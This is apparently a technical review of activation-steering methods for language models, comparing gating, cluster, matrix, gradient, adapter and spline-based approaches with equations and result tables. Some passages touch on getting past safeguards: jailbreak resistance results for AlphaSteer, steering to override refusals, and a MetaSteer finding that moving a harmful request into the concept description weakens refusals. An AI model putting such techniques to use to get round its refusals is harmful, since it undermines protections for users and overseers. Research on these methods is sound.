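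The other reply uses a version of DSAS that trains the gates together with LinEAS, in a model that is already being steered. This version has no mismatch at its training strength, and the paper takes its similar performance as a sign that the mismatch matters little. Its toxicity was higher than the ordinary version's on Qwen 1.5B (5.2% and 6.1% with its two gate functions, against 4.0%) and Qwen 7B (12.9% and 14.8%, against 12.8%), but lower on Gemma (1.6% and 0.9%, against 2.3%). The Gemma result could equally suggest that matched probes help.

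Joint training also changes the steering maps, the loss and the way the gate is fitted, so harm from those changes could hide any benefit from matched probes. A cleaner experiment would keep the vectors fixed and refit only the probes, one layer at a time, on activations already steered at the earlier layers. It would then compare the original and refitted gates at the same α.

CLAS avoids most of this problem because it trains its sensing vectors with steering on at every block. The training completions come from people or another model, but in use the vectors are applied to the steered model's own text, which may drift away from those examples as the answer gets longer.

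## Choosing the steering direction from the current activation

Scaling a stored vector never turns it. The simplest way to make v(h) turn is to store several vectors and pick between them.

### One vector per cluster

The method in *IDEEA* does this inside attention heads. At each head it collects activations from positive and negative examples of a concept. K-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, then sorts each set into n clusters. A candidate direction runs from the centre of a negative cluster to the centre of a positive one:

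vⱼᵢ = C⁺ᵢ − C⁻ⱼ

The method pairs each negative cluster with exactly one positive cluster. With six clusters there are 720 possible pairings, and the method chooses the one whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity. The reasoning is that all the directions express one concept, so they should point roughly the same way.

That assumption limits how far the direction can turn. On the weekday circle, the seven correct "one day later" directions point all the way round, and their average pairwise cosine is −1/6. A wrong pairing could send five days up the two sides of the circle and two back down. Its average pairwise cosine is about −0.05, so the method would select it over the correct pairing.

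While the model generates text, one of two rules picks a direction for the current activation a. The nearest-cluster rule finds the closest of all 2n centres and uses the direction of its pair. The min-perp rule picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to a:

perp(v) = |v − (v · a / a · a) a|

Min-perp is meant to change the direction of a, and so its meaning, as little as possible. Its formula ignores sign, so a vector pointing exactly opposite to a also scores zero. Nearest-cluster divides activation space into regions with flat boundaries, while min-perp divides it into cones that meet at the origin. Under both rules, v(h) is constant within a region and jumps at the boundary.

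IDEEA tests six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, because a model can be truthful by declining every question. Like IDEEA, ITI steers selected attention heads, but it uses one fixed vector for each head. SEA replaces the activation with the sum of two projections of it.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
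|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

The average gain over the unsteered model was 34.2% for min-perp, 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI. Much of the difference comes from Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a very low score. Without that model, the average gain was about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. Min-perp did better than ITI, the closest control, on four models and worse on two.

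SEA's steering direction also varies with the activation, although *IDEEA* classes the method as input-independent because every input goes through the same projections. If P is the combined projection, SEA shifts the activation h by (P − I)h, which depends on h. The table therefore compares two kinds of varying direction with each other and with a fixed one.

The team suggests that a fixed vector tends to push chat models into truthful but useless answers such as "I have no comment". The results for Llama 2 7B partly support this. ITI raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, although outright refusals fell from 37% to 31%. Min-perp cut uninformative answers to 15% and refusals to 8%, and SEA did slightly better on both.

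Results on other tasks, all with Llama 3 8B, depended on the selection rule. Steering with min-perp raised the success rate for turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones from 12% to 51%, compared with 46% for CAA and 37% for ITI. Without steering, the model answered 74% of toxic prompts safely. Min-perp and ITI both raised this rate to 79% and nearest-cluster raised it to 85%, but a fixed direction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features) raised it to 92%.

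### How many regions the data can support

With more regions, the direction can follow the representation more closely, but each region's vector comes from fewer examples. A simple, stylised calculation, which is not a published result, illustrates this trade-off.

If the correct direction turns steadily through a total angle of T radians, and k equal regions each use the direction at their midpoint, the angular error within a region is spread evenly between −T/(2k) and T/(2k). The average squared error is then A/k², where A = T²/12. For a full circle, T is 2π and A is about 3.29.

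The second source of error is noise. If B is the squared error of a vector built from all the data, a vector built from 1/k of the data has a squared error of Bk. The total is

error(k) = A/k² + Bk

which is smallest at

k = (2A/B)^(1/3)

With B = 0.1, the best k is about 4. Ten times as much data reduces B to 0.01 but raises the best k only to about 9. The typical error in direction falls from 45° to 21°.

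In most of Braun's datasets, vectors computed from about 150 pairs reached a cosine of 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of 18° and a squared error of 0.1. This roughly implies that four regions work best with 150 pairs and nine with 1,500. If the direction turns through only 60° in total, A is 0.09, and one vector does better than two with 150 pairs. Surfaces need more data than curves because k regions on a two-dimensional surface form a grid only about √k regions wide, so the error from curvature falls as 1/k instead of 1/k².

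In the IDEEA experiments on Llama 2 7B, scores peaked at five or six clusters, but the team tried only two to six, so the best number may be higher. The calculation also assumes a smooth curve. If the activations instead form separate clusters, the right k is the number of those clusters, and dividing them further only adds noise. Raval and colleagues found that different k-means clusters within a single dataset on corrigibility worked best with different steering vectors, which is consistent with both a smooth curve and separate clusters.

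Two variants of IDEEA show that a more flexible choice of direction can lower scores even when the data stay the same. The first steers from the nearest negative centre to the nearest positive one without requiring them to be a pair, which allows n² directions instead of n. It scored lower than nearest-cluster on all six models, by 0.033 on average. The centres are equally well estimated in both versions, so the loss must come from bad combinations of centres. The second variant also allows the numbers of positive and negative clusters to differ for each head, and it scored a further 0.041 lower.

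### Masking coordinates

*GAPS* keeps one stored vector and uses two gates to select which of its coordinates, which the paper calls neurons, to add. The gates act on each coordinate separately, alongside a token-level gate g(h) taken from CAST or DSAS.

The first gate is fixed before generation. It asks how well coordinate d separates the source examples (the unwanted behaviour) from the target examples:

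AUROC_d = probability that h_d is larger for a random source example than for a random target example

A value of 0.5 means the coordinate carries no information about the behaviour. The gate keeps a coordinate if

|AUROC_d − 0.5| > 7σ₀, where σ₀ = √((N_src + N_tar + 1) / (12 N_src N_tar))

N_src and N_tar are the numbers of examples, and σ₀ is how much AUROC would vary by chance for an uninformative coordinate. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps coordinates whose AUROC lies outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61. The margin around 0.5 grows as the sets shrink. With 32 examples of each, the number in the main DSAS experiments, the margin would exceed 0.5 and no coordinate could pass. Even a coordinate that separated the sets perfectly could pass only with at least 34 of each.

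The second gate reads the current activation. It models the values of each coordinate as two normal distributions, one for source examples and one for target examples, and computes

p(source | h_d) = N(h_d; μ_src, σ²_src) / [N(h_d; μ_src, σ²_src) + N(h_d; μ_tar, σ²_tar)]

where N(x; μ, σ²) is the height of the normal curve at x. The gate opens when this probability is above one half. If the two curves are equally wide, that happens when the coordinate is closer to the source mean than to the target mean. With m_sep and m_post as lists of ones and zeros from the two gates, the full update is

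h′ = h + α g(h) (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Setting some coordinates of a steering vector v to zero changes its direction. The cosine of the angle between v and the masked vector is the square root of the fraction of v's squared length that the mask keeps, so a mask that keeps half the squared length turns v by 45°. For example, masking one coordinate of v = (1, 1) gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), and masking both gives the zero vector.

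None of this requires a fitted manifold, but the gates can't capture a curve, because each coordinate's gates use statistics for that coordinate alone and a curve is a relation between coordinates. On the unit circle, for example, the squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, and a separate mean and variance for each coordinate can't capture that. The mask also can't reverse the sign of a coordinate, so the masked vector stays within 90° of v, whereas following the weekday tangent all the way round would require each coordinate to take both signs. The result also depends on the choice of axes, since masking the same vector in rotated coordinates would remove different parts of it.

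Each coordinate switches on or off abruptly, but one coordinate usually carries only a small part of v, so the direction as a whole changes in many small jumps. The decisions for individual coordinates can be inaccurate. If the two curves are equally wide, a coordinate with an AUROC of 0.61 has means only 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the posterior gate would classify about 58% of its values correctly.

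The GAPS experiments steered layer 15 of two models to reduce toxicity, and separately to stop them mentioning seven everyday concepts such as football and clouds. They used each method's best α within the limits from the DSAS experiments (5% on perplexity and 3% on MMLU), but measured MMLU by the average probability of the right answer. Toxicity is reported as the percentage of continuations that are toxic, and concept mentions as a percentage of the unsteered score.

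| Method | Toxicity, Gemma-3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma-3 4B | Concepts, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 | 64.66 | 66.78 |
| CAST + AUROC gate | 2.78 | 3.20 | 69.88 | 62.36 |
| CAST + posterior gate | 3.06 | 2.16 | 46.36 | 61.83 |
| CAST + both (GAPS) | 2.14 | 2.12 | 49.45 | 61.35 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 | 67.96 | 66.38 |
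| DSAS + AUROC gate | 2.06 | 3.18 | 71.28 | 63.94 |
| DSAS + posterior gate | 1.26 | 1.86 | 56.20 | 60.36 |
| DSAS + both (GAPS) | 0.48 | 2.32 | 53.05 | 59.24 |

Adding both gates to CAST or DSAS improved results in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was on Gemma, where DSAS with both gates left 0.48% of continuations toxic, compared with 3.52% for DSAS alone. The choice between CAST and DSAS mattered less. DSAS was slightly better on Gemma toxicity, while CAST was better on Qwen.

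The two gates give different evidence about local steering because only the posterior gate makes the direction depend on h. The AUROC gate never changes during generation, so m_sep ⊙ v is another fixed vector. Its improvements in six of the eight comparisons suggest that the original vector contained harmful or useless parts, as the experiments by Azizi and colleagues also suggested.

The posterior gate also affects how much to steer, because the mask removes most of v when few coordinates look toxic. Searching over α corrects for the vector being shorter on average, but not for its length varying from token to token. A useful control would shorten the full vector at each token by as much as the mask does, without changing its direction. The team also tested a gate that opens when a coordinate is within 2.5 standard deviations of the source mean, and it did worse than the posterior gate every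 time. But that gate would stay open for about 99% of source values, so it is a weak control for the change in direction.

The posterior gate assumes that source and target are equally likely beforehand. The team notes that this assumption should change where most text is harmless. It is more reasonable behind a token-level gate, because that gate already concentrates steering on suspicious text.

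### Multiplying the activation by a matrix

A learned matrix Δ offers a smooth alternative:

h′ = h + λΔh

This form can produce the tangent to the weekday circle, which is h rotated by a quarter turn. The matrix's effect depends on the targets used to fit it. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fits a matrix so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones.

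The first condition uses a null-space constraint. The null space of a set of activations contains the directions in which none of them has a component. Sheng and colleagues write Δ = Δ̃P, where P projects onto the null space of the harmless activations, so P removes a harmless activation before Δ̃ acts on it. Real activations have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so in practice P keeps the directions in which harmless activations have the smallest components and removes those activations only approximately.

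The second condition is a regression. With malicious activations as the columns of H_m, it chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖ + a‖Δ̃P‖

where a controls how strongly large matrices are penalised. Every column of R is the same vector r. The solution in the paper has R as its leftmost factor, so every output of the fitted matrix is a multiple of r:

Δh = (w · h) r

for some fixed vector w. AlphaSteer therefore learns a strength and never turns the vector. It has the same form as CLAS, without the constant term, and changes smoothly because w · h is linear in h. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* argues that AlphaSteer is harder to interpret than a scalar gate because its behaviour comes from three interdependent estimation steps. But once the matrix is fitted, w · h is also a single number that can be read off for each activation.

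Sheng and colleagues tested three models against seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Each cell below gives the average percentage of attacks the model resisted, followed by a utility score that averages the model's results on two maths tests, general instructions and safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
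|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Vector always on | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the effect of permanent steering with almost no loss of utility, without changing the steering direction. For refusal, choosing when and how strongly to steer appears to be enough.

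CAST's low utility comes mainly from scoring zero on both maths tests in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think its gate misclassified maths problems as malicious prompts. One would expect such errors when a threshold set on everyday instructions is applied to unfamiliar text, and including maths among the harmless examples used to tune the gate might have prevented them. AlphaSteer has a similar weakness in principle, because nothing keeps w · h small for a harmless prompt that differs from the ones used to build P.

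For the matrix to vary the steering direction, R would need a different target for each prompt. A designer would then have to know the right direction for every training activation, which isn't necessary with a single refusal vector.

### Following the slope of a score

Another approach is to fit a score to the activations and move in the direction that increases it fastest. K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trains a small neural network to recognise K styles, such as conversational tones, from an activation. It then applies

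h′ = h − α∇L(h), where L = (mean logit of unwanted styles) − (mean logit of wanted styles)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers L.

K-Steering's direction changes in jumps because its network uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the network is linear and its logits have a constant gradient. When a unit switches on or off, the gradient jumps. K-Steering is therefore also a region method, and training the network sets the borders. Smooth units would remove the jumps, and a loss based on probabilities instead of logits would let the direction vary within each region.

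Oozeer and colleagues built two datasets, one with six tones and one with ten debating styles, and compared single-step K-Steering with CAA on three models. They used a second classifier, applied to the model's final layer, to measure how much steering raised the probability of the target styles. For single styles, the rise was 0.17 to 0.56 with K-Steering and 0.02 to 0.43 with CAA. For combinations of three styles, it was at most 0.09 with either method. CAA did better in one case, pairs of tones on Mistral 7B, where the rise was 0.12 with CAA and 0.09 with K-Steering.

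The second classifier may favour K-Steering because it has the same design as the one that supplies the gradients, although it was trained on different data. A language model's judgments of the generated text matched the classifier's winner in 10 of the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences. In another test, which steered every layer and searched a wide range of strengths, K-Steering beat CAA on two of six style combinations, tied on two and lost on two.

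Taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient each time generally helped at low strengths, but at high strengths the text soon became incoherent. Each step also adds computation. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that the classifier needs training and works only for the attributes it was trained on.

A smoother version replaces the network with similarity to stored examples. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, score an activation by its average similarity to target examples bⱼ minus its average similarity to source examples aᵢ, using

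k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

The gradient of this score is

u(h) = (1/σ²) [mean of k(h, bⱼ)(bⱼ − h) − mean of k(h, aᵢ)(aᵢ − h)]

The steering direction u(h) moves the activation h towards target examples and away from source examples, and each example's influence depends on its distance from h. The method rescales u(h) to a chosen length and adds it to h. If the similarity is an ordinary dot product, the method produces the fixed difference-of-means direction.

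Like the number of regions above, the width σ controls how local the steering direction is. With a small σ, the direction depends mostly on a few neighbours, so it reflects local structure but also their noise, while a large σ averages over all the examples. Abdullaev and colleagues set σ to the median distance between examples, which may leave little local variation because distances between points in thousands of dimensions are often similar. If every distance equalled σ, every weight k would be 0.61 and u(h) would be a multiple of the ordinary difference-of-means vector. The direction can also still flip abruptly where u(h) passes through zero, such as midway between two groups whose contributions cancel, because rescaling gives even a tiny u(h) the full length.

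Abdullaev and colleagues report that their method had stronger effects than the alternatives on the four standard behaviours that responded to steering. On overriding refusals, it beat a fixed vector on Gemma and Qwen and matched it on Llama. These results support the method as a whole, but we would need to compare different values of σ to tell how much of the gain comes from turning the direction.

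A steering direction that is the gradient of a score can't move every day on the weekday circle forwards by one. That would require the score to keep rising all the way round, yet it must return to its starting value after a full turn. The forward component of the gradient therefore averages to zero around the circle, just as it does for a fixed vector. A gradient can still move every day towards a single target such as Wednesday, so these methods are better suited to reaching a target than to repeating an increment.

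### A direction set by the whole context

MetaSteer doesn't store a direction or compute one from h. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, adjust the four weight matrices that each attention layer uses to compare tokens and pass information between them:

W̃ = W + λABᵀ

A and B are thin trained matrices that limit each change to rank 16, so its direct output can vary in at most 16 dimensions. The user's message contains an instruction and a description of the concept to steer towards. The adapters are the same for every message, but their effect depends on the tokens they act on. Here, v depends on the whole context instead of h alone, and it changes smoothly because attention is built from smooth operations.

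Jafari and colleagues train the adapters on pairs of answers, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, so that the model learns to prefer the first. They used about 165,000 pairs for the Qwen and Llama models and about 62,000 for the Gemma models. Each model needs training only once and can then take descriptions of concepts that weren't in the training data. This makes MetaSteer closer to fine-tuning combined with prompting than to adding a vector.

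They compared it on six models with the best method they knew for each of three benchmarks. On AxBench, where the best alternative was prompting, a combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency rose in every model. It rose from 0.97 to 1.62 on Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 1.53 to 1.59 on Qwen 3 4B. Scores for controlling the language of the answer also rose in every model, by 0.7 to 9.9 points. Scores for personality traits rose slightly in three models and fell slightly in the other three.

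The gains sometimes had drawbacks. On Gemma 2 2B, the AxBench concept score rose from 0.74 to 1.42, but the instruction score fell from 1.77 to 1.47. Jafari and colleagues also found that moving the harmful part of a request into the concept description could weaken refusals. None of these comparisons isolates the value of a context-dependent direction, because none includes a fixed vector for each concept trained on the same pairs.

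A separate analysis measures how activations move from one sentence of an answer to the next. These movements were somewhat similar across answers to the same instruction, with an average cosine of about 0.31 between corresponding steps, compared with 0.06 after the sentences were shuffled. But the answers came from the concept datasets, so the finding is more about how models represent such texts than about what the adapters do. In this analysis, "curvature" means how much the path through successive sentences bends, which is unrelated to whether a concept's activations lie on a curved manifold.

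The more relevant analysis asks how far MetaSteer's shift agrees with a fixed vector. For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues computed

s = cos(v, mean over instructions i of [h(i, c) − h(i)])

where v is the difference-of-means vector for concept c, and h(i, c) and h(i) are final-layer activations with and without the concept in the message. They averaged s over the six models. Agreement was higher for concepts that change the whole answer in the same way, such as its language or format. It was lower for concepts such as framing an argument, where the right change depends on what the answer says.

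Jafari and colleagues caution that a low s shows only that the shift disagrees with v. Another fixed direction might match the shift well, and s doesn't measure how many dimensions the activations occupy. Because s is computed from the mean shift, it also can't show whether the direction depends on context. If the shift pointed 60° to one side of v for half the instructions and 60° to the other side for the rest, the mean would lie exactly along v and s would be 1. If the shift were identical for every instruction but pointed well away from v, s would be low.

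The shift h(i, c) − h(i) also includes the effect of adding the concept's description to the message, which would move the activation even without the adapters. A better test would measure how much the shifts for individual instructions vary around their mean, both with the adapters on and with them off.

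## Testing local steering against movement along a fitted curve

The weekday circle is simple enough that we can quantify each kind of local steering on it before turning to real models. The circle has radius 1, the fixed vector v = (0, 1) points up, and the cosine between v and the tangent at angle θ is cos θ.

### The remedies on the unit circle

A cautious gate might open only where the cosine between v and the tangent exceeds 0.5, which covers the arc from −60° to 60°. Steering then no longer moves any activation backwards, but two thirds of the circle gets no steering, including every day except Monday and Tuesday. Opening the gate wherever the cosine is positive adds Sunday and Wednesday, but there each unit of steering moves the activation only 0.22 along the circle and 0.97 off it. No steering strength helps at 90° and 270°, because v is perpendicular to the tangent there.

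Storing several directions works much better. Seven straight chords, each running from one day to the next, form a closed path. With k chords, the largest gap between path and circle is

1 − cos(π/k)

which is 0.099 for seven chords and 0.025 for fourteen. Doubling the number of chords cuts the gap to about a quarter.

Following the tangent produces an error in the other direction. A single step of length 0.5 ends at distance √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.118 from the centre, 11.8% outside the circle. Five steps of 0.1, with the tangent recomputed after each one, end 2.5% outside. Taking n equal steps with total length s ends at distance √(1 + s²/n).

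| Remedy | Where activations move forwards | Distance from the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Half of the circle (the other half moves backwards) | Grows with the step |
| Gate at cosine 0.5 | One third | At the gate's edge, 1.7 units off per unit forwards |
| Strength equal to the cosine | Everywhere except 90° and 270° | Very large per unit forwards near those two points |
| Seven chords | Everywhere | At most 0.099 inside |
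| Fourteen chords | Everywhere | At most 0.025 inside |
| One tangent step of 0.5 | Everywhere | 0.118 outside |
| Five tangent steps of 0.1 | Everywhere | 0.025 outside |

Tangent steps also accumulate error, because nothing returns the activation to the curve. After 63 steps of length 0.1, which add up to about the circumference of the circle, the activation is at a radius 28% too large. Rescaling h to length 1 after each step would fix this, but only because this circle is centred on the origin. For a curve of unknown shape, correcting the error requires a model of the curve.

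### Steering along a spline

Wurgaft and colleagues built such a model for Llama 3.1 8B in May 2026. They used four kinds of question: which weekday or month comes k steps after another, which letter comes one or two places later, and how old Bob is if he is k years older than Alice. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question at layer 28, late in the model.

To fit the curve, they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) and averaged those that shared a correct answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through these averages, called centroids. The spline forms a closed loop for weekdays and months and has two free ends for letters and ages. A function s maps a position u on the spline to a point in activation space. For letters and ages, u is the answer's rank, and for weekdays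 and months, it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two principal components.

To move from the centroid h₀ of one answer to the centroid h₁ of another, the two methods follow different paths as t goes from 0 to 1:

linear steering: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

manifold steering: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁), where s(u₀) = h₀ and s(u₁) = h₁

For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 waypoints along each path and inserted every waypoint into 16 prompts from the same task.

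Both methods overwrite the activation instead of adding to it. A prompt whose own answer is Friday receives the same point on the path from Monday to Thursday as any other prompt. This is steering to a position. Steering by an amount, such as "one day later", would mean reading the position u off the prompt's own activation and moving it along by δ:

h′ = h + s(u + δ) − s(u)

The experiments don't test this version, so they leave open how reliably one can read u from a new activation.

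Along the spline, probability passes from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumps between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes get more probability than any one answer. This may be because the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the circle's centre, where no day is much closer than the others.

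They scored each path with a second spline, fitted to the model's outputs instead of its activations. For each answer, they averaged the probability distributions that the unsteered model produced, took square roots, and drew a spline through the results. The energy of a path is the sum over its waypoints of

−log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where p is the steered output and q is the closest distribution on the output spline. The sum inside the logarithm measures overlap. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common.

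| Task | Number of prompts | Energy, linear | Energy, manifold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

The ratios are similar, but the absolute differences vary a lot. Spread over 50 waypoints, the weekday energies correspond to a typical overlap of 0.98 for the straight line and 0.99 for the spline. For ages, the overlaps are 0.76 and 0.90. Most weekday waypoints therefore give fairly natural outputs under either method, and the difference probably comes from a minority near the middle.

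Manifold steering's gain over linear steering may not come entirely from the middle of the paths. Both paths run between the same two centroids, but they share endpoints only within the 64 fitted dimensions. Linear steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation, while manifold steering replaced the 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Linear steering could therefore score worse even at the endpoints, because it discards more of the prompt's activation.

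Judging by the sizes of the prompt sets, this probably isn't the main cause. The 49 weekday prompts can differ from their average in at most 48 directions, so 64 components capture everything that distinguishes them. The two kinds of replacement should therefore agree at the endpoints for weekdays, and also for the 48 letter prompts. The gain on these two tasks (2.7 and 2.9) is about as large as on months and ages (3.0 and 2.6), so most of the gain probably arises between the endpoints.

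Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces by giving the model long random walks over a grid of arbitrary words. After about 2,000 words, the model's activations reflected the layout of a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted sheet moved the prediction up or down the grid and left its horizontal position nearly unchanged. Steering along the other coordinate did the reverse. Straight-line steering again made the prediction jump between the two end positions.

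### What the energy score rewards

The two splines are similar even before any steering, because both use the same type of curve to connect averages over the same groups of prompts in the same order. The activation spline also passes exactly through every intermediate centroid. A path from Monday to Thursday therefore includes the average Tuesday and Wednesday activations, while a straight line misses both. Inserting an average of natural activations is likely to give a natural output.

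Like the spline, a path of straight segments could pass through every centroid. If the centroids were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, this path would stay within 0.099 of the circle for weekdays and 0.034 for months. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the spline only with a single straight line between the endpoints, so we can't tell from their energies how much of the benefit comes from passing through the intermediate answers and how much comes from following a curve between neighbours.

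At a centroid, manifold steering is nearly the same as the region method of Shafran and colleagues with α = 1, which moves an activation all the way to the centre of a chosen region. The two methods differ between centroids, where the score depends most on assumptions. An even blend of Tuesday and Wednesday counts as natural because the output spline passes near it, whether or not the model ever produces such a blend. If weekdays are seven discrete states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, there may be no natural behaviour between them to reproduce. This objection applies less to ages because their 91 centroids lie close together.

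Distances along the activation spline correlated with distances along the output spline at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, 0.999 for letters and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated with the output distances at only 0.89, 0.53, 0.71 and 0.36, respectively. The high spline correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that pass through the ages from 10 to 100 in order will both show distances that grow with the difference in age. If their steps are fairly even, we should expect a correlation near 1 whatever shape the curves have.

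There is better evidence that the score measures something real. The fitting doesn't guarantee that the model's later layers will map the activation spline onto the output spline, so a smooth path of activations could have produced a jumble of outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output spline and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The search bent the path towards the activation spline. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, the optimised paths scored 0.77 for weekdays (against 0.42 for straight lines), 0.75 for months (0.32), 0.78 for letters (0.23) and 0.47 for ages (0.24). So the curve isn't only a product of averaging activations, although the match for ages is loose.

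The paper's experiment on a small video model adds less evidence. The model predicts frames of a car in a valley, and the paper computes "behaviour", a distribution over positions, from an activation's distance to points on the activation spline. Close agreement between behaviour and activations therefore partly follows from that definition. The predicted frames are more independent evidence. Midway along the straight path, the car appears blurred or in an ambiguous place, while along the curve it moves smoothly uphill.

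A stricter test would leave out one answer, for example by fitting the weekday spline without Wednesday and checking whether it still passes close to Wednesday's activations. On the ideal circle, a chord from Tuesday to Thursday misses Wednesday by 0.38, so a curve that captured the shape should come much closer than straight segments. Scoring steered outputs against distributions the model has produced, instead of a spline through their averages, would remove most of the remaining advantage.

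### A learned alternative on the same tasks

The four tasks also supply the nearest thing to a direct contest between geometric methods. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, used the same model and layer to compare linear steering, the spline, and a path that needs neither labelled centroids nor an order for them. They train a network φ to map activations to coordinates in which straight-line distance matches the difference between the model's outputs. Length in activation space then follows from

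G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

where J(h) holds the derivatives of φ, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. A small step d has length √(dᵀG(h)d). Steps that change the output are long and steps that don't are nearly free, and the method follows the shortest path.

The learned path reached the intended answer on all four tasks, giving it 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability that the better of the other two methods did. It also lowered energy by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months. For letters and ages, its energy was worse even though it gave the target a higher probability, so a path can succeed at reaching its target without having low energy. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" has little reason to care about the model's outputs at intermediate points on the path.

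The method doesn't need labels for individual prompts, but it does need a fixed list of answer tokens, such as the seven days of the week, to compare outputs. Oozeer and colleagues describe their data as finite and clustered. They claim that a useful smooth approximation exists, which is compatible with discrete weekdays, without claiming that there is a true smooth manifold.

### A coordinate with real values in between

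Using numbers avoids the problem of defining what lies between two days. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's prediction for the next one closely matched the distribution that had generated the list. The distribution's mean, μ, is therefore a coordinate with meaningful intermediate values, and the correct output for each value is known in advance.

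They varied μ from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the activations formed a visibly curved line. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with μ fixed at 500 produced another curve. They then tried to move activations from μ = 300 to μ = 500 without changing the spread. Linear steering, which added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300, moved the predicted mean to 500 but made the distribution much too wide. Steering along a spline through the average activations at intermediate values of μ kept the output much closer to the intended distribution.

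This comparison addresses one objection to the energy score, because the target is a distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100 rather than a point on a fitted curve. By comparison, an even mixture of the two starting distributions would have mean 500 and standard deviation 224. The evidence consists of plots, with no summary score for either method, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. The curve was also fitted to averages from nine means, including 500. A target of 525, or a spline fitted without 500, would test the curve between known points.

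Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise the nine means. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, so linear probes can read the mean well even though its activations bend. A probe that separates 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the line, which they interpret as a sign of curvature. But accuracy would also fall if the activations lay on a straight line, because a probe with its cut-off at 325 would put 400 and 450 on the same side. Only a test that moves the cut-off with the pair would show that the direction itself has turned.

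Sarfati and colleagues also used the probes to steer, interpolating between probe directions as μ changed rather than pushing along one probe difference throughout. This kept the standard deviation near 100 while the mean rose, but only between about 300 and 500. A steering direction that changes with the activation still has to be correct everywhere it is used.

In another of their experiments, the model's activations left the curve without any steering. They switched the source of the numbers from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 halfway through a list. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became much more spread out and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. As the evidence moved the model from one mean to the other, its activations passed through states of high uncertainty instead of following the curve of constant spread. Linear steering had produced roughly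 the same effect by accident. The fitted curve is therefore the right path only for changing the mean while holding the spread fixed.

Holding one property fixed while changing another also requires more data than fitting a separate curve for each property. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the shifts from their two separate curves, but the predictions did not match the true averages. A designer would have to fit the whole surface, and each further property multiplies the number of combinations to sample.

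### Curveball steering

The methods so far rely on a known set of answers. Curveball, which Raval and colleagues introduced in March 2026, needs only the usual two sets of examples, one with a behaviour and one without. It therefore applies to traits such as power-seeking, which have no known set of answers comparable to the calendar.

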